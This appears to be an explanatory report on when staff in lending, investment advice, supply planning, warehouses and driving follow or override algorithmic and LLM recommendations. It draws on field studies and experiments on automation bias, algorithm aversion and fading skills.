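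The US car lender restricted high-risk loans worth more than 125 per cent of the car's value and charged more for them. It also had to compete with other lenders for each loan, so an underwriter who wanted to win the business had a reason to favour risky borrowers just below that threshold. Human underwriters accepted weaker borrowers just below it and offered them especially low rates. The software had no incentive to win business, and after three years its loans just below the threshold had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans.

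Competition also affected suppliers in the slider experiment. When several wanted the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, and their sales orders grew more. This is harder to call a mistake, because the model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, and accepting a higher risk of late payment to win a large order may be sensible. A manager who judged such overrides only by late payments would count them as failures.

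Jansen and colleagues found that the software's lead over human underwriters was larger on unusual or complicated cases. Its profit margin was 4.1 percentage points higher than the underwriters' in the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, and 1.9 points higher in the quarter with the highest. The lead also grew with complexity, which the researchers measured by how hard it was to predict whether a borrower would default. The largest loss in the Chinese data likewise comes from borrowers who already had loans elsewhere.

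These results are compatible with the benefits of private information, because files can be difficult for different reasons. If an applicant has five debts and an irregular income, the file contains plenty of data that are hard to combine, and software combines them better than a loan officer does. If an applicant's payslips stop three months ago, the file lacks information that a phone call might provide. A loan officer should therefore be reluctant to override the tool in the first case but readily investigate in the second.

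Chen and colleagues see the loss on borrowers with several loans as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the officers' screen flags these cases and the tool should be better at them. One officer told them that with more than ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model". But nobody tested whether these officers would have accepted the same advice from a colleague. The officers may instead have offered generous terms because another lender was competing for the borrower.

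**Pay and workload.** In July 2024 the Chinese company began giving the default rate of an officer's loans the same weight as the number of loans approved when it evaluated officers. Its evaluations had previously included no explicit measure of loan quality. After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and ties to the borrower's home province no longer clearly reduced profit. However, officers who were behind on approvals lost the company more money than before, as did those who asked again for documents the tool had processed. Busy hours and holidays, which had made no clear difference before, began to reduce the officers' contribution. The company also separated its approval and sales departments at about the same time, so the new evaluation may not have caused all these changes.

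The figures in the table are associations, and some have other plausible explanations. For example, an officer who plans to triple a credit line has more to justify and may write a longer comment, so long comments could accompany large changes without improving them. The results also depend on how much customers would have borrowed under the tool's smaller limits. When the researchers assumed that customers would borrow the same amount as long as the limit allowed it, only two of the five information measures and one of the four measures linked to algorithm aversion or fatigue still mattered, but all three measures of conflicts of interest did. A lender with limited time for checking overrides could reasonably start with those in which the officer has something to gain.

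### Alert reviewers, auditors and analysts

None of these lending studies shows whether fraud investigators get into the habit of dismissing alerts, but one suggests that workload matters. The loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study contributed less during busy hours, even though each approved only about three loans per working day and spent half an hour in a meeting on each application. Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019), cited in the same paper, found that stock analysts' forecasts became less accurate as their workload built up over the day. The effect could be larger for fraud investigators, who may review dozens of alerts a day, most of them false, or smaller, because dismissing an obviously false alert takes less thought than setting the terms of a loan. A bank can measure the effect by putting closed fraud cases back in the queue as tests and comparing how many its investigators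 catch early and late in a shift.

The evidence Chen and colleagues cite on auditors comes from experiments, not records of real audits. They cite two studies by Commerford and colleagues (2022 and 2024), one on complex accounting estimates, as examples of professionals relying less on AI even when this makes their work worse. Auditors in an experiment have no client to answer to and no partner reviewing the file, and the presence of either could change how far they follow the tool.

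Research on stock analysts uses real forecasts, but much of it doesn't test whether analysts follow AI recommendations. Cao and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst and then gave it human analysts' forecasts as an additional input. The human forecasts helped most with companies that had thinly traded shares, volatile earnings, mostly intangible assets or a risk of financial distress. As in the lending results, people added most where public data describe a company poorly. But because the software made the final forecast, the study can't show whether analysts would follow the tool wisely if the final decision were theirs.

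Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provides more direct evidence that analysts use LLMs in their daily work. Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) studied analysts who lost access during the ban and found that LLM use influenced both how they made forecasts and what they predicted. A change in forecasts during the ban shows that analysts had been relying on the tool, but not how often they had accepted its mistakes. The models available in 2023 were also much weaker than current ones.

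### Investment advice with a banker's name on it

When a banker uses an AI tool to advise an investor, the banker decides how much of the tool's output to pass on, and the investor decides whether to follow the banker's advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied both decisions at a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers a new investment, shares in personal loans.

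The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. It was right 73 per cent of the time. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the network's risk rating. They earned €10 for a correct recommendation on loans drawn at random, and they had the final say.

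The bankers moved towards the network's view after seeing its rating, but their final advice on whether to invest still differed from the network's in 30 per cent of cases. They saw only the risk rating, not the recommendation that the network derived from it, so these were not overrides in the usual sense. Their advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the network's, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 27 bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 8 points to a gain of about 2, so it is evidence against a large loss of accuracy but does not rule out a smaller one.

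The researchers then approached customers at two branches in October and November 2021. The 130 people in the analysis each decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. At least one in ten participants would receive the real proceeds of one of their decisions. The researchers randomly assigned the customers to three groups. The first received the network's advice, labelled as coming from an AI. The second received the bankers' advice, labelled as coming from a banker who had worked with an AI. The third received the same advice as the second, but the label mentioned only the banker.

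On the four loans where the network and the bankers gave the same advice, customers followed it 79 per cent of the time when they knew a banker had been involved and 68 per cent when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 for the safer ones, though the smaller gap could have been due to chance. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both, so the higher rate did not seem to come from combining a person with a machine.

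Yang and colleagues report that customers with the banker's advice received payoffs 45 per cent higher than those with the AI's. This figure overstates the gain in money because it was calculated using logarithms, which give avoiding a near-total loss far more weight than it has in euros. If 8 customers in 100 had received €100 instead of nothing, and nobody else's result had changed, the same method would show a gain of about 45 per cent, although the average payoff would have risen by only €8.

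The labels used in the branches differed in more than whether they mentioned a banker. For example, customers in the AI group were told how accurate the network was, while those who heard only about the banker were told about the banker's experience. To isolate the effect of the banker's involvement, the researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 in which everyone received the same advice and was told that the adviser was right about 70 per cent of the time. Among the 87 participants analysed, those who thought a banker had been involved followed the advice 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the others. The gap was 7 percentage points after adjusting for differences between participants.

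Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed that an AI would be right about 70 per cent of the time and a banker less often. Whether they followed the advice seemed to depend instead on emotional trust, meaning how comfortable they felt about depending on the adviser. Participants who had been unsure of their own choices reported more emotional trust when a banker was involved, and those who reported more trust followed the advice more often. But participants answered the questions about trust after deciding, so some may have expressed trust because they had just followed the advice. The explanation is plausible but needs a larger test.

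Customers' comfort with advice doesn't depend on whether it is right, so putting a banker's name on it can lead them to follow bad advice as well as good. Suppose the name leads customers to follow the advice in 79 of 100 decisions instead of 68, and has the same effect whether the advice is right or wrong. If 70 per cent of the advice is right, about 8 of the 11 additional decisions are good and 3 are bad. If only 40 per cent is right, about 4 are good and 7 are bad, and the customers would have been better off with the AI label. Yang and colleagues warn against applying their result to unreliable tools.

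The same risk arises if bankers approve the tool's output without reading it. Their approval does not improve the advice, but customers will still hear that a banker was involved and may follow it more readily. A bank that advertises human involvement therefore needs to measure how many of the tool's errors its bankers correct, because its customers will probably check the advice less carefully.

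## How far planners, warehouse workers and drivers follow recommendations

Supply planners see the results of their overrides much sooner than loan officers do, but field studies suggest that many still don't learn which recommendations to change. Staff at some companies change most of their software's forecasts, and the changes that lower a forecast improve accuracy much more than those that raise it.

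### Forecasts that planners change

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from 2003 to 2005 at four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. The forecasting software was simple by current standards. It mostly used exponential smoothing, which projects past sales forward and gives recent sales more weight. Forecasters then met colleagues from sales, marketing and production to review the figures and change any they thought wrong.

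Override rates varied widely. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the food company changed 92 per cent of its forecasts and the other two manufacturers just over 60 per cent each. The retailer changed 8 per cent in one group of products and 14 per cent in another. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the retailer had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, or about 6,500 each. They probably had no time to change most of them, so the low rates don't show that they trusted the software more.

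The table gives the results from the earlier version. An error is the gap between forecast and sales, as a percentage of sales. A change goes in the wrong direction if, for example, staff raise a forecast and sales turn out lower than the software predicted.

| Change | Average error before and after | Median error before and after | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raise a forecast | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 34% |
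| Manufacturers lower a forecast | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 28% |
| Retailer raises a forecast | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 51% |
| Retailer lowers a forecast | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 21% |

Overall, the manufacturers' changes reduced their average error by 3.6 percentage points, a modest gain given that the drug company alone spent about 80 hours of managers' time a month on review meetings. When the manufacturers raised forecasts, their average error rose but their median error fell, so the rise came from a minority of increases that were badly wrong. If they had made only the downward changes, the average error across the same forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin give a figure of over 20 points, but it covers only the lowered forecasts. They accept that few companies could ban upward changes, and a planner who knows about a promotion needs some way to allow for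 it.

Percentage errors exaggerate the harm done by upward changes, because a forecast that is too high can be wrong by more than 100 per cent and one that is too low can't. If a planner forecasts 300 cartons and 100 sell, the error is 200 per cent. The exaggeration can't explain why upward changes went in the wrong direction more often. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, reanalysed the drug company's forecasts with a measure that doesn't have this flaw. Downward changes reduced the error by 20 per cent and upward changes increased it by 11 per cent, so the difference at that company was real.

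Small changes often made forecasts worse, while larger ones tended to improve them. The manufacturers' small increases, those below the median size, were in the right direction only 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. For large increases the figure was 74 per cent. The likely reason is that planners risk a big change only when they have good information, whereas they may make a small one just to show that somebody has reviewed the figure. The drug company's data show this pattern only for cuts. Its increases made forecasts worse on average, whatever their size.

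Even a change in the right direction can make a forecast less accurate if it goes too far. Suppose the tool forecasts 100 cartons, the planner raises this to 125, and 110 sell. The planner was right to expect higher sales, but the error has grown from 10 cartons to 15.

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the bad increases mainly to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. The data don't fit well with another possible explanation, that planners were right about a promotion but wrong about the month in which customers would respond. After a manufacturer had changed a forecast in the wrong direction, 43 per cent of its upward changes in the next period were wrong too.

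The retailer's results were poor for a different reason. Its forecasters were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than the most likely sales, so that the shelves would stay full. This resembles the newsvendor rule, which also sets stock above the forecast when running out is expensive, but the forecasters had never worked out how large the margin should be. They also called the result a forecast, which could mislead colleagues. In the yoghurt example, the rule adds 13.5 cartons to a forecast of 100. If a planner has already added them to the forecast and the software adds them again, the order rises to 127 cartons and the expected cost rises from about £50.80 to £60.50.

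### Why the habit lasted

Fildes and Goodwin first visited a drug company in 2004, seven years after it bought the forecasting software it kept until 2015. They watched its review meetings and interviewed staff, then returned years later to ask what had changed. They found that staff were altering the forecasts before the meetings began. Forecasters chose how many months of past sales the software should use, or dragged its trend line with a mouse until the result "looked right". One admitted not knowing how the software calculated its forecasts.

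The company hadn't kept the original automatic forecasts, so the researchers recreated them with similar software. The recreated forecasts had a median error of 14.8 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for the versions that the forecasters had altered, so the alterations barely improved accuracy. The review meetings then changed 62 per cent of the altered forecasts, and only 51 per cent of those changes brought the forecast closer to actual sales. The company's records understated how often staff departed from the software, because the "system" forecast in those records already included human judgement.

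In the meetings, managers looked for a cause behind every recent rise and fall in sales, although many were probably random. One explained a strong month by saying that the company always did better in November, then added, "Having said that we didn't last year, did we?" This habit is different from algorithm aversion, because a manager who sees patterns in random variation might change a colleague's forecast as readily as an algorithm's.

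The arrangement also suited product managers, who could show how well they knew their markets, and senior managers, who received figures that appeared to come from advanced software. Staff liked the software largely because they could easily change its forecasts. Nobody checked whether the changes helped, and this seems to have been common. In a 2007 survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, only 44 per cent of forecasters said they checked whether their changes improved accuracy.

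The practice lasted for many years, but the accuracy figures come from 2003 and 2004, so they don't show that it did the same harm throughout. Fildes and Goodwin cite a study by Franses and Legerstee (2009) in which 53.5 per cent of adjusted forecasts were worse than the statistical model's. They also cite several later studies, up to 2018, that report similarly high rates of intervention. The statistical models involved mostly extrapolate past sales, so a current tool that already includes promotions and weather would leave planners less to add.

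### Orders, stock and prices

An override can make a forecast less accurate and still help the business. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied orders for 19,417 combinations of product and store in five branches of a supermarket chain. An automated system proposed the orders, but store managers could change them and consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

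The system ignored the cost of handling goods in the store. Suppose it proposes 50 cases of tinned tomatoes for Friday, but staff can unpack only 35 in their normal hours. The manager orders the other 15 for Wednesday, when staff have spare time. Storing those cases for two extra days at 5p per case per day costs £1.50, while unpacking them on Friday would take an hour of overtime at £18. A system that counts only the cost of stock would record this override as a loss of £1.50, although it saved the store £16.50.

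Managers also seemed to change orders to sell more by keeping shelves better stocked. The researchers inferred both motives from which products' orders managers moved, such as those that come in large cases relative to their daily sales. They then built a method that learns from the managers' changes to adjust the automatic orders. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. The study covered only five stores, but it suggests that override records, like UPS drivers' complaints, can reveal something the tool leaves out.

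Companies can also let people correct an algorithm's inputs. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises papers in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at a US car-parts chain. Letting staff adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92 per cent on average.

In the yoghurt example, a planner using this approach would tell the tool to expect demand of 115 cartons during the promotion. The tool would then add its usual margin and order 128.5. Because the planner supplies the private information and the software does the arithmetic, the safety margin is less likely to be added twice.

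The adjustments at the car-parts chain paid most on three kinds of products:

- **High-margin products.** Each lost sale costs more, so correcting a forecast that is too low is worth more.
- **Products with little sales history.** The algorithm has few data to learn from, and staff may know about similar parts.
- **Products from large suppliers.** The reason is less obvious, but staff may hear more about these suppliers' plans.

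Kesavan and colleagues also conclude that forecast accuracy is not enough to judge such a system, because accuracy and profit do not always rise and fall together. A retailer that copied the method used for the four British companies could ban profitable changes because they made the forecasts less accurate.

The *Introduction* cites an earlier, less favourable field experiment on letting merchants override a tool (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) as part of the evidence that rejecting recommendations can harm performance. Changing an input may be safer than replacing the final answer, because the tool still calculates the order. To test this, a company would have to let some staff change inputs and others replace the final answer, for the same products.

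Price overrides are harder to judge than order overrides, since a shop never sees how much it would have sold at the other price. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied whether managers at a fashion retailer followed price recommendations. The *Introduction* cites their work as evidence that a better interface can reduce algorithm aversion. Following the recommendations more often would raise profit only if the recommended prices were better than the managers' own.

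### Packers and drivers

A warehouse packer finds out almost immediately whether a recommended box is too small. Sun and colleagues (2022) ran a large field experiment in a warehouse to test an algorithm that anticipates when packers will depart from its recommendations. Baek and colleagues cite the experiment as showing the value of designing tools to account for such departures.

Recommending a larger box can save money if packers are likely to switch to it anyway. Suppose the larger of two boxes costs 10p more, and a packer who tries the smaller one and gives up wastes 20p of working time. Recommending the smaller box then adds 30p each time the packer switches, while recommending the larger one adds 10p every time. The larger box is therefore the better recommendation when the chance of a switch is above one in three, even if a perfectly patient packer could have used the smaller one.

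This calculation assumes that packers will keep behaving the same way, whatever their reasons. They may switch to larger boxes because fragile goods need padding, in which case the tool has learned something useful about the products. But if they switch because the larger boxes are within easier reach, the warehouse will keep paying for them when moving a shelf would solve the problem. It can find out whether the larger boxes are needed by checking whether the items would have fitted safely in the smaller box.

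Drivers, too, may depart from recommendations because of knowledge or habit. UPS drivers have little choice of route, but ride-hailing drivers are freer. In a field study by Liu and colleagues (2023), which the *Introduction* summarises, a platform introduced an algorithm that recommended where drivers should go. Drivers were less likely to follow it when its advice conflicted with their experience of a place at that time of day, or with what other drivers were doing.

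Past experience can give drivers real local knowledge. One driver may have learned over many evenings that few passengers leave the station at six o'clock, but another might avoid the station because of one bad evening. A crowd of drivers heading for the same street may know about a concert or may be copying one another. To tell these cases apart, the platform could compare drivers' earnings when they ignored its advice with their earnings on similar occasions when they followed it. If they earned more when they ignored it, they probably had information that the algorithm lacked.

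These drivers were choosing where to look for work, whereas a delivery driver has a fixed list of stops. A carrier could still apply the test to travel times. If drivers save time by skipping the same builders' yard every Monday morning, the opening hours in the tool's data are probably wrong. If one driver takes the same detour every day and arrives later than planned, habit is the more likely reason.

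Some drivers also react to whether a message is labelled as coming from a chatbot. In an experiment with more than 11,000 truck drivers, described in the *Introduction*, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a voice chatbot for a logistics dispatcher. Drivers engaged with it less when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech reduced this effect. As with the banker's name on investment advice, a more human presentation can make people more responsive without improving the content.

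### People, LLMs and ordering formulas together

Newer tools can place an LLM between the formula and the planner. Baek and colleagues tested several such arrangements on 1,320 simulated ordering problems. Of these, 600 used sales data from the clothing retailer H&M, and the rest used invented demand patterns. The formula was a stock-target rule like the one used for the tinned tomatoes. In a separate classroom experiment, 69 volunteers managed stock for three H&M products.

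The scores below are profit as a percentage of what the store would earn if it met all demand and never had anything left over. The scores on the 1,320 problems are for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Arrangement | 1,320 problems | Three classroom problems |
|---|---|---|
| Formula decides | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| LLM decides | 49.4 | – |
| LLM estimates demand, formula decides | 50.1 | – |
| Formula recommends, LLM decides | 53.8 | 48.2 |
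| Formula recommends, person decides | – | 46.6 |
| Formula and LLM recommend, person decides | – | 53.4 |
| LLM decides, person gives guidance every four periods | – | 46.4 |

The LLM helped most when deliveries were unreliable. In a third of the problems, each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The formula kept counting lost orders as stock on its way, so it ordered too little. In the tinned-tomato example, the order would be 110 cases too small if the 110 on their way never arrived. The formula scored 15.4 on its own in these problems, and the score rose to 38.5 when the LLM could revise the formula's order.

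When demand varied randomly around a steady average and deliveries were reliable, the formula scored 80.2 and the LLM alone 65.3. The LLM sometimes treated random variation as a real change, much as the drug company's managers did. Costs also had little effect on its orders. When shortages became much more expensive relative to leftover stock, the LLM's share of periods with stock left over rose only from 74 to 76 per cent, while the formula's rose from 47 to 60 per cent. A planner therefore has reason to be wary of an LLM's order for goods that are expensive to throw away.

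In the classroom, Baek and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a different arrangement for each product. Participants did best when they saw the formula's order, the LLM's order and the LLM's reasons, and then made the decision themselves. On average they scored about 7 points more than with the formula alone, and about 5 points more than the LLM scored on its own. These differences were too large to plausibly be due to chance, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

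Giving people less control removed the benefit. When the LLM placed the orders and participants could only send it written guidance every four periods, the score was 46.4, no better than the 48.2 without human guidance. The researchers acknowledge that more frequent guidance or a better interface might change this.

Participants seemed to help by noticing things the LLM missed. They ordered more than it recommended when deliveries had gone missing. For a blazer, they ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached. The researchers tracked the average gap between the participants' orders and the LLM's, which is different from an override rate. If half the participants add 20 units and the other half remove 20, the average gap is zero even though everyone has overridden the tool.

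A higher average could mean that weak players copied the LLM while strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same problem both with and without the LLM, so the researchers couldn't measure each person's gain directly and instead calculated the smallest share of people who must have gained. Suppose 70 per cent of people would score 50 or less by the better of two routes: deciding without the LLM or leaving every order to it. If only 30 per cent score 50 or less when they work with the LLM, at least 40 per cent must have done better with it than by either route.

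By this method, at least 30 to 60 per cent of people gained, depending on the product. The lower figure is uncertain because the method takes the largest gap between two groups of only about 20 people each, and two such groups would often differ by more than 10 points by chance. The average individual gain was clearly above zero for only one of the three products.

The results are still more encouraging than those of the average experiment, in which people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. But the participants had no jobs or grades at stake, and they handled one product at a time instead of hundreds. The game also showed them how much customers had wanted to buy even when the product was out of stock, which a real planner rarely knows. A company could reasonably try the same arrangement with its own planners, but it shouldn't expect the same gain.

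### How the two sectors compare

| | Lending and investment | Ordering, packing and driving |
|---|---|---|
| When the outcome is known | After months or years, or never if the bank refuses the loan | After minutes for a box, days for a store order and weeks for a monthly forecast |
| What staff may know that the tool doesn't | Why a debt rose, or whether a family will support the borrower | A missing delivery, a local event or how much staff can unpack |
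| Who bears most of the cost of an error | The lender, a wrongly refused applicant or the investor | Usually the company, sometimes a customer or a driver |

The field evidence doesn't show that planners override recommendations more skilfully than loan officers, although seeing outcomes sooner should help them. The Chinese loan officers studied by Chen and colleagues added to profit even though loans take months to repay. They spoke to each applicant for half an hour and had to write down their reasons. The drug company's managers saw new sales figures every month but continued to make poor upward changes to forecasts. They often had no new information to add, and they couldn't compare their results with the original forecasts, which nobody had saved.

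In both sectors, people improve most on the tool's recommendations when it has little relevant data. Loan officers improved results when they could explain an unusual cash flow, and staff at the car-parts chain did so for products with a short sales history. Both groups can also have reasons to depart from good advice. A loan officer may want to approve more loans or favour someone from the same province, and a planner may give in to a sales team that expects too much from its own promotion.

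Errors in finance more often fall on someone who had no part in the decision, such as a refused applicant, than errors in logistics do. A supermarket that orders too much yoghurt, for example, mostly wastes its own money. Investors who use a robo-adviser are an exception in finance, because they make the choice and bear the result themselves. The *Introduction* reports that Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied investors who could accept or reject a robo-adviser's proposals to rebalance their portfolios. Leaving the choice to the investors cost them very little compared with automatic rebalancing.

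This difference also makes it easier for a retailer than for a bank to test overrides by random assignment. The retailer risks some spoiled stock and lost sales, while the bank would refuse some applicants, or give others loans they couldn't repay, because of the group they were randomly assigned to.

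## Finding the cause when people follow too much or too little

Suppose a tool recommends approving a loan, and the loan officer approves it even though the latest payslip in the file is three months old. She may not have opened the payslips, or she may have decided that a usually reliable tool wasn't worth checking. She may have noticed the gap but feared being blamed if she overrode the tool and was wrong. Or, after years of following the tool, she may no longer know what such a gap means. The log would look the same in every case, but training would probably help only in the last one.

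Alberdi (2009) warns that people who use the term "over-reliance" may misunderstand its causes and choose ineffective remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. A manager therefore needs to look for evidence in the records that favours one cause over another, and then test that explanation.

### Too much to watch

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point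 on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent of these students followed all six.

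Workload alone can't explain the missed events, because both groups had the same joystick task. Excessive trust doesn't explain them well either, because the students who used the aid thought it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so reminding staff that a tool makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

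The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who did not. It added about 13 correct responses per 100 events when it worked and reduced them by about 52 per 100 when it failed. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five.

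*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. Many fraud investigators and store planners work this way, answering phone calls while they go through hundreds of alerts or products.

If attention is the problem, reviewers should catch fewer errors when the queue is long, and the log should show relevant documents left unopened. Skitka distinguishes people who never look for contrary evidence from those who see it and discount it. Only the first group would benefit from more time or a clearer screen. Asking reviewers what they looked at is a poor way to tell the two groups apart. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" cues they had expected but that were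 not there.

### Less checking as the tool improves

People may also check less because checking has stopped being worth their while. Dell’Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes this with a simple model of a recruiter who decides whether a candidate is good enough. Let P be the chance that the candidate is good enough, given the tool's advice. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. She can find out the truth by making an effort that costs her C, or she can follow the tool for free. She makes the effort only if

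C < P < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.10, so that checking is as bad for her as a 10 per cent risk of error. If the tool puts the candidate's chance at 85 per cent, following it carries a 15 per cent risk of error, so she checks and is always right. A better tool might put the same candidate at 92 per cent. The risk is then only 8 per cent, so she follows the tool and is right 92 per cent of the time, which makes her decisions less accurate than they were with the worse tool.

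The recruiter now gets 0.92 on average instead of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, so she isn't being careless. Her employer loses only if a wrong decision harms the business more, relative to her time, than it harms her. The model also assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong, so it implies that algorithm aversion is always harmless. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this rules out cases in which the tool is more accurate than the person.

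He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international skills survey that included test scores, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter had either no tool or one of three, and he told those with a tool how accurate it was. The two imperfect tools were conventional prediction algorithms, not LLMs. The table combines his estimates for the last 32 applications, which exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

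| Recruiters had | Tool alone was right | They followed it | They were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker tool | 75% | 53% | about 75.5% | 29–30 seconds |
| Stronger tool | 85% | 74% | about 74.5% | 19 seconds |
| Near-perfect tool | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the stronger tool made recruiters less accurate. The gap in accuracy was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). He bases his conclusion on a second measure, which gives extra credit for confident right answers. On its scale of 1 to 10, recruiters scored about 7.4 with the weaker tool and 7.2 with the stronger one, a borderline significant difference (p ≈ 0.05).

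The table also doesn't fit the idea that recruiters with the stronger tool simply followed it too much. If they had copied every recommendation, they would have been right 85 per cent of the time instead of 74.5. They also spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, so they had hardly stopped paying attention. The clearest effect is that recruiters spent almost 50 per cent longer on each application when they knew their tool was wrong a quarter of the time. Recruiters with the near-perfect tool still overrode about 15 per cent of its recommendations, and nearly all of those overrides must have been wrong.

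A larger experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that effort matters. Its 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many firms create the same imbalance by letting staff accept a recommendation with one click but asking them to fill in a form to change it.

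Unlike a lack of attention, a lack of effort persists when the queue is short. Officers would spend less time on each review after the bank announced that a new version of the tool was more accurate, even on quiet afternoons. To confirm the cause, the bank could pay a randomly chosen group of officers a small reward for each planted error they catch. If their catch rate rises, they could have found the errors before but had too little reason to look.

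### Blame for overrides only

A bank officer who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the tool, but if she overrides a good one, the mistake is hers alone. Suppose a right override helps the bank as much as a wrong one hurts it, so that she should override whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure she is right. If a wrong override hurts her standing with her manager five times as much as a right one helps it, she will want to be more than about 83 per cent sure. She will then accept recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong whenever she is less sure than that.

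A bank officer who accepts recommendations she privately disagrees with, because she fears blame, could still have an excellent record, with few overrides and nearly all of them right. An expert who overrides only when she has good reason could produce the same record. The bank can distinguish between these explanations by collecting officers' first judgements in a form that managers can't trace to individuals. If officers privately disagree with many recommendations that they later accept, and are often right, fear of blame is a likely explanation.

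Direct evidence from banks or logistics firms that feeling accountable makes people check automated recommendations more is hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues. Telling some of the pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to do both.

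Bengio and colleagues list greater accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for automation bias. Judging by the arithmetic above, greater accountability could make the bias worse if the organisation investigates only overrides, because accepting the recommendation would then be even safer for the person deciding.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice but has to handle the most difficult situations.

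A referral band can have the same effect in a bank. Once the tool decides the easy applications, officers see only borderline ones and lose their sense of what an ordinary file looks like. New officers may never learn it, which makes them worse at noticing an unusual file.

Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. The study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined colonoscopies in Poland. The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found a growth that could become cancerous fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, which is 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The researchers compared periods before and after the hospitals introduced AI, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

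Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. The study is weaker evidence of lost skill, because people who already think less critically may use AI more.

A bank can check whether officers are losing skill by giving them closed files without the tool's recommendation, as in the regular tests Di Santi and Florida propose. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 74 to 68 per cent, the bank would need about 900 files in each period, so it would usually have to combine several officers' results. The tests should allow plenty of time, because officers who do well when unhurried still have the skill and more likely lack the time or motivation to use it in their daily work.

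### Mistakes that people hold against a machine

The best-known explanation for people following recommendations too little is that they forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would make the predictions that determined their bonus. People who had seen the model's predictions, errors included, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

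Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Participants made a numerical estimate, such as how popular a song would become, then received advice and could revise their estimate. They gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

Several differences in design may reconcile the two results:

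- **Visible errors.** Logg and colleagues' participants got advice without first watching the algorithm make mistakes.
- **The alternative.** The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's.
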